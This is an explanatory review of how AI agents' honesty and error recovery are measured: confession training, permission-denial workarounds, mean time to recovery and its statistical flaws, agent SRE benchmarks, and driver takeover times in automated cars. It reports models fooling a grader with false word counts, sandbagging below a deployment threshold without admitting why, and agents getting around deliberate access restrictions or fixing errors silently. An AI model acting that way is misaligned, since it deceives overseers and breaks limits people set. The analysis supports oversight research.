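OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that, unlike those above, directly trains a model to report its errors. After answering, the model receives a separate request for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so during training a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for admitting it.

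In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, even where the count was wrong. These labels could fool an automatic grader. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might cheat on a task but confess honestly, even if the same weak grader scores both. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training favours the trick. A false confession may also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but a true one is easy to write and verify, because the model only has to point to the trick. If the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, training favours honesty.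 OpenAI tested this by training a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The grader's judgements of the answers became less accurate as the model learned to fool it, while the model's confessions improved until it admitted nearly all its violations.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 8.8% if the model broke them in half of its responses, and 44% if it did so in 10%. According to OpenAI, almost all the misses came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. That is reassuring about the model's honesty, but an overseer also needs to hear about mistakes the model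 hasn't noticed.

The January 2026 follow-up compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After the training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to state that it had failed an objective as a result. But results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. In most of the failures, the confession included the wrong answers but not that the model had submitted them to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline, but whether the wrong answers were deliberate is probably the most important part of the confession for an overseer.

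They also gave confessions to a monitor. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's reasoning, and in some it did better. Some of the tests measured the influence of factors such as hints, which a confession about broken instructions isn't designed to reveal. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may honestly answer people's questions and still leave out what they didn't think to ask about. They add that a confession, like reasoning read after an incident, comes too late to prevent anything.

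Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked three models about four traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to each trait on 17.5% to 20% of questions, and two Qwen models on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been true, since language models do invent citations without being trained to. If a model falsely confessed after a fifth of its harmless runs, an overseer would soon stop reading its confessions.

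According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. The paper notes that such training could make a model worse at its main job, and proposes avoiding this by putting an "honest persona" in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model works.

### When the error is a human restriction

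A mistake in arithmetic is an error regardless of anyone's goals, but many of the errors an agent encounters are simply obstacles to its goal, and these can include restrictions that a person has put in place.

Kaynar's benchmark includes "permission denied" among its faults, along with timeouts and locked databases. A run counts as correct if the agent gets the right result through a valid workaround, and as an honest failure if the agent reports that it has no access. Agents did worst on permission denials by the benchmark's main score, with only 6.6% of runs correct. But they stopped and reported the problem in 78.1% of these runs, which an overseer could consider the best result in the study.

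The scoring is reasonable for that benchmark, because the researchers provided a legitimate alternative route for every task. In a real company, an agent that can't open the payroll file may find a copy in an old backup. Using it is helpful if someone set the file's permissions by mistake, but it's a breach if the company wanted to keep the agent out. The error message is the same in both cases. An agent that is good at overcoming obstacles may get around a deliberate restriction too, as some agents did in 2026. Gupta notes that stopping to report a denial may be appropriate even when the task fails. But the benchmark's overall score still counts such runs as failures, so a developer who trained an agent to maximise that score would have no reason to make it stop.

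Self-correction is weak evidence that anyone controls the system. In the ISO/IEC specification, the controller is a person or another external agent who compares the output with what they expected. A model that corrects itself instead compares the output with its own understanding of the goal. If that understanding is wrong, better self-correction makes the model more effective at doing the wrong thing. The model might even reverse an overseer's changes because they look like faults.

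Silent fixes cause a different problem because they leave people unaware of the error. Suppose an agent that pays invoices notices that one supplier's amounts are in dollars instead of euros and converts them without telling anyone. The payments are correct, and the recovery time is close to zero. But the finance department doesn't learn that its supplier records are wrong, and the next system to use them may not detect the error. The fix also doesn't improve what Sterz calls the overseer's epistemic access, because she doesn't learn how often the agent has to correct itself, which she would need to know before giving it larger payments.

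Fewer uncorrected errors still lighten the overseer's load, even if the agent reports nothing. Tsui argues along these lines that models that reliably correct their own errors are more trustworthy. If an overseer has time to investigate 60 problems a day and the agent leaves 100, she can't get to 40 of them. If self-correction halves the number of problems, she can investigate all 50 and has time left over, which would reduce harm.

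These numbers probably overstate the benefit, because the remaining errors are the ones the model couldn't notice. Kaynar's results suggest that many will be plausible answers based on incomplete data, which are also hard for people to spot. The overseer may have fewer errors to investigate but catch a smaller share of them. An agent could make her job easier by recording what it changed and why whenever it fixes an error, and by asking before it works around a denied permission. A benchmark could test for both behaviors, for example by including some restrictions the agent should respect and counting a workaround as a failure.

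## Mean time to recovery, from software operations to AI agents

If agents can correct some of their own errors, it is natural to measure how quickly they do so. Software engineers already measure recovery speed with mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average recovery time over a set of incidents. According to Dark Reading, MTTR originated in manufacturing as the average time to repair a failed part. Such parts wore out fairly predictably, so the average was a good estimate of how long the next repair would take.

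### Recovery time and availability

Engineers usually combine MTTR with mean time between failures (MTBF), the average time that a system works between the end of one failure and the start of the next. Together they give the system's availability, the share of time it is working:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR).

A service that works for 99 hours on average and then takes an hour to repair has an availability of 99%. Either halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures raises this to about 99.5%, so users who only care about total downtime have no reason to prefer one over the other. But if each failure immediately sends out a thousand wrong payments, doubling the time between failures roughly halves the damage, while faster repair doesn't reduce it.

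Some engineers measure MTBF from the start of one failure to the start of the next, which includes the repair. Availability is then 1 − MTTR/MTBF, and the service in the example has an MTBF of 100 hours. Confusing the two conventions causes little error when repairs are short, but a large error when repairs take about as long as the uptime between them.

The starting point for measuring recovery time also varies. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) measures mean time to detect from the onset of a failure to its detection, and MTTR from detection to recovery. If a fault begins at 9:00, someone notices it at 9:50 and the system is back at 10:00, the recovery time is ten minutes by this definition, but an hour if measured from onset. NIST's guidance on response times doesn't settle which starting point to use, so two organisations could follow it and report very different recovery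 times for the same incident.

### Google's simulation

Davidovič tested whether MTTR can show that a company has become better at handling incidents in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report for Google. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) The report used incident durations from three companies. According to Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022), the companies had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents in total, including 173, 103 and 609 in 2019.

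Davidovič used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times. Each round compared two random samples of incidents, with every incident in one sample shortened by 10% to simulate the effect of a tool that worked. MTTR did not reliably show the improvement, and it often improved when nothing had changed. Davidovič concluded that MTTR and similar statistics are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends in incidents.

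The cause is that incidents are few and their durations vary widely. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a reply to the Google report, uses an artificial distribution modelled on one of the three companies. Half of the incidents end within 70 minutes, but 5% last more than nine hours. The mean is about 153 minutes, more than twice the median, because a few long incidents account for much of the total. In a year with 100 incidents, one three-day outage adds over 40 minutes to the MTTR, while a tool that shortens every incident by 10% reduces it by only 15 minutes.

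If a company compares 100 incidents from this distribution before the improvement with 100 after it, a rough calculation suggests that the MTTR will rise about a third of the time, even though every incident became 10% shorter. By the same calculation, if nothing has changed, the MTTR will still fall by 10% or more about a third of the time, so a manager who buys a tool that has no effect has a fair chance of being able to report an improvement of that size.

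Nash found similarly uneven durations in the Verica Open Incident Database, which then held 1,856 public incident reports from 610 organisations. Reports analysing the database advise organisations to stop using MTTR.

### Larger samples and other statistics

*Measuring Incident Duration* accepts that the mean is misleading but argues that recovery times are still useful. It replaces the mean with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives very long incidents less weight. It then counts how often a statistical test at the 5% level detects a real improvement.

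| Real reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Improvement detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year can detect a halving of its recovery times within two years, but would need 80 years to detect a 10% reduction reliably. Eighty such companies could collect the same number of incidents in one year. Pooling their data would be sensible, although they would first have to agree on when an incident starts, and differences between them could hide a small effect.

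Davidovič also found that the geometric mean works, but that it requires at least 500 incidents. The difference probably comes from what counts as success. With 500 incidents in each group, the geometric mean would move in the right direction about 91% of the time, but the change would be statistically significant only about 26% of the time. Davidovič allowed exceptions for very large changes, such as an 80% reduction, and for very large datasets, such as the storage company Backblaze's records of hard-disk failures. The median and the 95th percentile did not work well.

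However, the geometric mean tracks harm less closely. Suppose a team has three incidents of 10 minutes and one of 1,000 in one year, then three of 5 minutes and one of 1,500 the next. The geometric mean falls from 32 minutes to 21, while total downtime rises from 1,030 minutes to 1,515. If damage grows with downtime, the second year was much worse.

An average of incident durations also leaves out the incidents that people prevented. Nash gives an example from GitLab in 2019. An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team found that a certificate had expired and that they had lost the key needed to replace it. Production services were running only because their old connections were still open, and any interruption would have locked them out. The engineers planned the repair before that happened. This was excellent oversight,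 but there was no outage, so there was no recovery time to measure. A team that prevents many short incidents this way may even see its MTTR rise, because the long ones remain in the average.

Recovery times also reveal little about what happened during an incident. Nash quotes the engineer John Allspaw, who points out that two incidents of the same length can involve very different amounts of surprise, uncertainty and risk. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, Datadog engineers de Vesine and Luck (2025) add that using MTTR to judge rare events creates "perverse incentives".

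Small samples are less of a problem for AI agents, because a tester can cause thousands of faults on purpose. The objections about harm and prevention apply equally to agents.

### MTTR-A

Or (2025), in *MTTR-A*, adapted mean time to recovery to groups of AI agents that work together. A server that crashes is obviously down, but agents can keep running after their reasoning has drifted away from the task or their shared memory has become inconsistent. Or calls such failures cognitive faults and measures how long the group takes to return to coherent work. The time has three parts:

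recovery time = detection time + decision time + execution time.

If an agent starts searching for the wrong customer, a monitor has to detect the error, software or a person has to choose a remedy, and the remedy has to run. Remedies include making a new plan, returning to an earlier state, retrying a tool and asking a person for approval.

Or formally defines recovery time as starting when a person or system detects the fault, so it excludes the time before detection. A fault that goes undetected has no recovery time to measure, whichever starting point is used.

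To get a figure for the whole system, Or averages each agent's recovery times and then averages the results across agents. This gives an agent with one fault as much weight as an agent with 99. If the first takes 60 seconds to recover and the second takes 2 seconds each time, the system's MTTR-A is 31 seconds, although the average recovery across all 100 faults took 2.6 seconds. Because a few recoveries can take very long, particularly those that wait for a person, Or also proposes the median, which the experiment uses.

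The paper then defines a *normalized recovery ratio*:

ratio = 1 − MTTR/MTBF.

Or proves that this ratio is never higher than the share of time the system is working. With *a* = MTTR/MTBF, the availability formula becomes 1/(1 + *a*), and the ratio is 1 − *a*. The difference between them is

1/(1 + *a*) − (1 − *a*) = *a*² / (1 + *a*),

which cannot be negative. If recovery takes 1% as long as the work between faults, the ratio is 0.99 and the true share is 0.9901, so the ratio is a very good approximation. If recovery takes as long as the work, the ratio is 0 although the system works half the time.

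A second theorem tries to account for variation in recovery times by replacing the average recovery time *μ* with *μ* + *kσ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation and *k* = √((1 − *α*)/*α*). According to Or, a recovery stays below this limit with probability at least *α*, but the inequality used in the proof guarantees only a probability of 1 − *α*. For *α* = 0.95, the formula gives *k* = 0.23 and a guarantee of 5%, whereas a 95% guarantee would need *k* = 4.36. The resulting lower limit on uptime is still true, because it is lower than the ratio from the first theorem, but its confidence level is wrong.

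### The 200 simulated runs

To test MTTR-A, Or used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. The test used 16 search queries, such as "tool retries and backoff", and a collection of news articles. In each run, the program searched for the article most similar to the query and flagged a fault if the similarity was below 0.6. It also flagged some faults at random. After flagging a fault, it picked one of four recovery modes by weighted random choice and simulated the decision and execution delays.

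| Recovery mode | Runs | Median recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Make a new plan | 93 | 5.94 s |
| Try the tool again | 42 | 4.46 s |
| Return to an earlier state | 44 | 6.99 s |
| Ask a person for approval | 21 | 12.22 s |

The overall median was 6.21 seconds. The four counts add up to 200, so the program recorded a recovery in every run. This is to be expected, since general news articles are unlikely to match queries about the reliability of AI agents. A low similarity may mean only that the collection had no relevant article, not that anyone's reasoning had drifted. The recovery times mostly reflect the delays Or programmed.

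The test was semi-simulated, according to Or, who leaves measuring accuracy to future work. A run counted as recovered once the recovery step was complete, whether or not the system then found a better article. The test therefore shows that the metric can be calculated, but not how quickly real agents recover or whether their recoveries are correct.

### How much of the time went to recovery

The reported MTBF was 6.73 seconds, so the ratio is 1 − 6.21/6.73 = 0.077. Or interprets this as about 8% of running time spent on corrective action, and in the next sentence gives roughly 10%. But the ratio is a lower limit on the time the system spends working, not the time it spends recovering. By the paper's own uptime formula, the system worked for

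6.73 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 52%

of the time, so recovery took about 48%. A system that spends almost half its time recovering from faults is not one that most operators would call stable.

The true share of time spent on recovery may be even higher. Or's formula for MTBF counts only the time from a recovery to the next fault, but the experiment's procedure uses the intervals between faults, which could include the recoveries. The reported figures suggest that they did. MTBF is 6.73 seconds and mean recovery time is 6.21 seconds, both with a standard deviation of 2.14 seconds, as one would expect if each interval consisted of a recovery plus about half a second of work. In that case, recovery took 92% of the time (6.21/6.73) and work took the other 8%.

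The mistake would have been hard to notice in a system with rare faults, where an operator who sees a ratio of 0.99 will correctly conclude that the system works about 99% of the time. But someone who reads 0.077 as the share of time lost to recovery has the scale backwards and could prefer a system with more faults.

### Human approval makes the score worse

Human approval was the slowest mode, at 12.22 seconds. Weighting the four published medians by their counts gives an average of 6.52 seconds. Without human approval, the average for the other three modes is 5.85, so removing the person improves the score by about 10%. (An average of medians is only an approximation to the mean.)

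The simulation used an optimistic estimate of human response time. If a person took five minutes to read and answer a request, the average recovery time with human approval would be 36.7 seconds, and removing the person would cut it by 84%. A company that set its engineers a target for recovery time would give them a strong reason to remove human approval.

Or acknowledges that human involvement provides necessary control in high-risk situations, but the experiment could not show this benefit. The program chose the recovery mode at random instead of sending the difficult cases to a person, and it did not check whether approval prevented a bad recovery, so human approval could only add time.

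The score leaves out the benefit of catching bad recoveries. In the simulation, approval took about 6.4 seconds longer than the average automatic recovery, so 100 approvals would add about 11 minutes. If a person catches one bad recovery among them that would have left a fault running for an hour, that more than makes up for the delay. If approval catches nothing, it only adds delay. An organisation has to record what people reject and check whether they were right to find out which is the case.

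Using the median partly avoids the incentive but also hides slow human responses. The approvals in the experiment probably all took longer than the median, so they could have taken 12 hours instead of 12 seconds without changing it. In Sterz's terms, the people in such a system could have lost all causal power, and the median recovery time would still be about six seconds.

### Faults that never enter the average

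Suppose two systems each have the same 100 faults. System A fixes 60 of them in 6 seconds each and misses the other 40. System B fixes the same 60 equally fast and also detects the other 40, which it fixes in 60 seconds each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 60 | 100 |
| Faults never detected | 40 | 0 |
| MTTR | 6 s | 27.6 s |
| Median recovery time | 6 s | 6 s |
| Total fault time, if undetected faults last an hour | 40 hours | 46 minutes |

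System B is better at everything that matters to the people affected, but its MTTR is more than four times as long. Median recovery time doesn't distinguish the systems. Reporting the share of faults detected would solve the problem, but operators usually don't know how many faults they missed, so they need to plant faults in a test to measure that share.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) reports that a workflow with pre-written fallback routes handled most tool failures but failed silently in 3 of 19 scenarios, continuing with incorrect results when several tools failed in combinations nobody had planned for. Bholani's alternative treats the tools as a map and calculates a new route whenever a tool fails. For example, if the usual payment and email services are both down, it sends a refund through another payment company and confirms it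 by text message. Finding the new route takes less than a millisecond. When no route exists, the system refers the problem to a language model instead of continuing.

This makes silent failures less likely, but the system still relies on signals such as timeouts, error responses and refused connections to detect that a tool has failed. A database that returns half of its rows without an error produces none of these signals. Kaynar's experiments showed that incomplete data is also the kind of failure most likely to lead agents to fabricate an answer.

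### Counting failed repairs

Later benchmarks handle unrepaired faults in different ways. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a running online service for 90 minutes and caused about 60 overlapping faults, some through faulty code changes. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The agent could inspect the alerts and act every two minutes.

Tian and colleagues report the median recovery time only for faults that the agent verifiably repaired. An agent that repaired only one of 60 faults, but did so within two minutes, would have an excellent recovery time. The figure also excludes any repair that would have taken more than twelve minutes. The researchers note that, oddly, an agent's typical time to locate a fault can be shorter than its typical time to detect one, because each average uses different faults.

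Their main score avoids this by counting every fault. An agent earns a third of a point for linking a fault to its alerts, another third for then locating the cause, and the last third for repairing it. The average is scaled to 100, and an attempt at a forbidden operation halves the score for the whole run. The best of ten methods scored 41.3. An agent that located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7, so the best score could have been reached with almost no successful repairs. The researchers report that agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was active.

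The benchmark also measures how much user traffic suffered errors or long delays, and divides this by the amount in a run with the same faults and no agent. Measures of oversight usually lack such a comparison. For online services, this ratio comes much closer to measuring harm prevented than recovery time does. It could also show whether faster repairs go with less disruption, once agents complete enough repairs to compare.

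Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *SREGym*, a benchmark of 90 problems. Each agent had up to 30 minutes, and they counted runs that reached the limit as 1,800 seconds rather than excluding them, to avoid survivorship bias from averaging only the successes. The table shows results from runs without added distractions.

| Agent | Failures fixed | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|
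| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 376 s |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 702 s |
| Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 771 s |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 1,349 s |

Speed is a poor guide to choosing an agent, since the fastest one fixed fewer failures than two slower ones and the slowest fixed the fewest.

The time limit removes only part of the bias, because an agent can also fail quickly. Codex failed in 36.3% of runs. If all of these had counted as 1,800 seconds, its average would have been at least 653 seconds. The reported average was 376 seconds, so many failed runs must have ended before the limit and counted as fairly short. An agent that submits a wrong repair after two minutes therefore gets a better time than one that keeps looking for the right repair.

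### Recovery without a correct repair

A service can recover without anyone finding the cause of the fault. In Clark's experiments, agents that had misdiagnosed the problem still fixed it between 22% and 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. With Sonnet 4.6, Stratus made an average of 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. A fix without a correct diagnosis may be fine for users, but an overseer who receives the wrong diagnosis has not learned how to prevent the next failure.

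A poor test can count an unrepaired fault as repaired. Clark and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, ITBench, a program that only restarted parts of the system repeatedly could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems. The restarts cleared the alert but left the defect in place. Their own benchmark checks the state of the running system instead.

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026), which adopts MTTR-A, states a similar limitation. It measures recovery time from when a monitor detects drift to when the system's internal behaviour is stable again. It notes that stability does not imply a correct answer, so an agent that settles on a wrong answer still counts as recovered by this definition.

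*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) warns that a recovery action may not address the cause of a failure, and proposes verification after each recovery. But verification adds to the recovery time, so it worsens a system's score on a recovery metric. In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), agents that restart parts of an online service had a median recovery time of 43.5 seconds: 5.2 for diagnosis, 4.8 for planning, 3.1 for verification, 0.1 for carrying out the command and 30.3 for the restart. Omitting verification would reduce this time by 7%. Omitting the language model would sometimes save more, since for some services recovery with an agent took about 23 seconds, 2.3 times as long as an automatic restart.

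*From Detection to Action* (2026), which tests AI agents that control industrial equipment after a fault, uses a better combination of measures. It records the time for each decision, the total time until the equipment is stable, and whether the agent chose a permissible plan and carried it out correctly. A fast but dangerous action therefore counts as incorrect.

### Waiting for an agent to recover

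An overseer who notices an agent's error has to decide whether to step in or give the agent a chance to fix it. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents using computers and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. These recoveries took a median of two steps on computer tasks and three on websites, though one took 78.

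On the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. On the tasks that all three attempted, each had a median recovery time of two steps. An overseer who compared only recovery times would think the models equally good, even though they differed in how often they recovered.

Agents were no more likely to complete a task when they recovered from only some of their errors than when they recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. A record with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so those tasks may have been harder. Still, one uncorrected error can ruin a task, and a mean recovery time calculated only from corrected errors leaves it out.

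Duan and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would recover from an error, using up to five steps ending at that error. Their method identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agents never fixed, depending on the model, so an overseer who relied on it would miss at least a quarter of them. The researchers did not test what happens when someone intervenes or weigh errors by how much damage they do. Waiting two steps is sensible if an agent has typed a city into the wrong box on a travel website, but not if its next step is to pay for the flight.

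## How fast drivers take back control from automated cars

Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, and the driver then has a few seconds to take over. Researchers have therefore used well over a hundred experiments to time drivers taking over, whereas benchmarks for AI agents mostly time software.

In most of these experiments, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the car steers and brakes by itself, and she often has a game or a film to keep her busy. When the car reaches its limit, for example because of an obstacle or missing lane markings, a sound or message called the *takeover request* signals her to drive. The *takeover time* usually runs from the request to her first deliberate steering or braking. The *time budget* runs from the request to when the car would hit the obstacle or pass its limit. Researchers may also score the manoeuvre, for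 instance by how hard she braked or whether she checked her mirrors.

### Five seconds' warning or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated automated car travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them the system was flawless and gave them an absorbing visual task. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal an accident in their lane. The automated car asked half of the drivers to take over five seconds before they would have hit the accident, and the other half seven seconds before. Another 17 people drove the route without automation or a warning. After exclusions, the analysis covered 28 drivers with automation and 13 without.

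| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving manually | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given five seconds' warning braked about a second sooner than those given seven, but still had about a second less to avoid the crash (5 − 2.06 = 2.94 seconds, compared with 7 − 3.10 = 3.90). Their manoeuvres were also generally worse, as they relied more on the brakes and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of the 15 made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. Comparing reaction times alone would therefore wrongly favour the shorter warning.

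Some of the evidence on quality is weak, because the groups were small and the difference in acceleration between the two warnings was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was much clearer. After automation, few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The simulation never put a car in the blind spot, so skipping this check could not cause a collision.

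Gold and colleagues varied how much warning time drivers got, rather than how fast they reacted. Their result suggests that time pressure makes drivers take back control faster but drive worse. It doesn't show that, among drivers given the same warning, those who react faster drive worse.

### Why takeover times vary

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much the average changed between two conditions within the same study. The effects of closed eyes and of sound each come from five or fewer studies.

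| Comparison | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound instead of only visual | −1.41 s |

Takeover times increase most when drivers are given more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people's ability to react quickly from their motivation to do so. In one study, participants who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, participants with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. The second group had little reason to hurry and could use the time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential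 hazard in driverless cars, tests show* reports times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in tests by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton. These handovers were non-critical, so the longest times may not have been hazardous.

Comparisons between studies can be misleading for the same reason. Within studies, takeover requests made people take over faster. Across studies, however, average takeover time was longer in conditions with a request (2.75 seconds) than in conditions without one (2.40 seconds). The studies that used requests also tended to involve more automation, more distraction and longer time budgets.

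The meta-analysis can't show how likely a crash is, because crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. Averages of recovery time similarly leave out undetected faults. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design target. They would rather engineers gave drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

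### Hands on the wheel before the driver understands

A driver can put her hands on the wheel before she knows why the car wants her to drive. It therefore helps to separate three intervals, all of which start with the request:

- Reaction time ends when she touches the controls or makes her first deliberate input, depending on the study.
- Time to understanding ends when she knows what the hazard is and where the other cars are. No pedal sensor records this moment, so researchers have to infer it from eye movements or questionnaires.
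- Time to a stable manoeuvre ends when the car is safely on its new course and no longer needs large corrections.

Researchers define reaction time differently. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that some researchers measure the time until the driver is physically ready, for example with her hands on the wheel. Others measure until she makes a conscious input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%. Physical readiness takes about the same time in different scenarios, possibly because it is largely a reflex. A car that timed only how quickly drivers put their hands on the wheel could therefore record similar results for an empty road and a pile-up. In the terms of ISO/IEC TS 8200, the transfer of control may be complete once the driver's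 hands are on the wheel, even though she has not yet applied any control.

Gold's experiment gives indirect evidence that understanding comes later. Drivers with a seven-second warning had about 3.9 seconds left when they first braked. Manual drivers who could see the accident for five seconds had about 3.8 seconds left when they first responded. But the drivers coming out of automation produced about twice the acceleration (5.7 m/s² compared with 2.9). Since they had about as much time as the manual drivers, they probably lacked knowledge of the traffic around them. This comparison is rough because that manual group had only five people.

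*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a larger simulator experiment. Drivers always had seven seconds' warning, but the traffic and distractions varied. The study measured situational awareness (how well a driver perceives and understands her surroundings) and spare capacity (her capability minus the demands of the task). Drivers with more awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive reactions, while spare capacity had more influence on the quality of the takeover. A fast response is therefore some evidence that a driver was aware of her surroundings, but less evidence that she could cope with them.

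These results come from models that predict performance, so they don't establish causes. The drivers also rated their own capability and the quality of each takeover in the same questionnaire afterward. A driver who had just avoided a crash may well have rated both highly.

There is no standard measure of takeover quality either. The 2026 review found 38 indicators, and bad driving can score well on some of them. For instance, a driver can achieve a long minimum time to collision, which is considered safe, by braking abruptly and endangering anyone close behind. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), drivers with better working memory were more likely to avoid collisions during takeovers, followed by those with better hand-eye coordination and more driving experience. This fits the idea that a successful takeover requires more than fast reflexes. But drivers with greater inhibitory control,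 the ability to suppress an impulse, had a higher risk of collision.

The review proposes setting the time budget by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In the studies that suggested a budget, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the buffer was 6 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time came after the driver's first response. In one experiment, the shortest buffer that met a preset collision rate was four seconds. A very long budget can cause problems, because a driver who sees no danger may mistake the takeover request for a false alarm. The review therefore proposes that outcomes improve and then worsen as the budget grows, but nobody has yet measured the whole curve.

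### Failures without a takeover request

A car can request a takeover only if it detects that it has reached its limit. Otherwise the failure is silent, and the driver has to notice it without a warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied such failures with 20 volunteers in a simulator. The car followed a bend at about 18 mph, then silently began to drift towards the edge of the road. The drift ranged from severe to almost imperceptible. If the driver did nothing, the car left the road after 2.2 to 19.5 seconds.

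If *F* is the time until the car would leave the road, the average time left when the driver took over was about

0.33 + 0.36 × *F* seconds.

Subtracting this from *F* gives the average reaction time. The table applies the formula to the four failures that each driver experienced repeatedly.

| Time until the car leaves the road | Reaction time | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.10 s | 1.13 s |
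| 4.68 s | 2.67 s | 2.01 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.23 s | 2.89 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.78 s | 3.77 s |

In the table, the slowest reactions go with the largest safety margins. The relationship reverses among takeovers from the same failure, where the car had drifted further the later the driver took over (correlations between 0.72 and 0.98). This is partly because the car kept drifting until someone took over.

Reaction speed is therefore a valid measure when the hazard is known, the deadline is fixed and the correct action is clear. Braking for a red stop sign and steering back into the lane after one of the failures in Mole's study both meet these conditions. The accident in Gold's study does not fully meet them, because the driver had to choose between braking and changing lanes without knowing what was behind her, and a fast swerve could have been the wrong choice.

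Takeover time measures only part of the effect of distraction, even in a simple task. When drivers in Mole's study also had to listen for target letters and count them, they took over about 0.2 seconds later on average. They also turned the wheel about 12% less for the same remaining margin.

In everyday driving, silent failures are also hard to time because no takeover request marks when they begin. A driver who never notices the failure has no reaction time. Mole and colleagues knew when each failure began because they had programmed it. In about 14% of the trials they analysed, the driver had not taken over by the end. These trials involved less severe failures, and the researchers kept them in their model by treating the drivers as reacting after the trial ended.

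The drivers left the road in only nine trials, but they knew that failures were coming and had plenty of practice. For a failure that would take the car off the road in two seconds, the model predicts that 1.3% of takeovers would come too late, or 4.4% with the listening task. Zhang's meta-analysis suggests that a driver who hasn't recently experienced a takeover might need another second. Adding that second, Mole and colleagues predict that the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on typical bends at 60 to 70 mph. They extrapolated from a slow simulated car, so the exact figure is uncertain.

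A takeover request can also come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars and found that, in the situations where they left their lane, the requests came only about half a second beforehand. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang's collection is 0.69 seconds, so a driver who waited for the request would almost certainly be too late.

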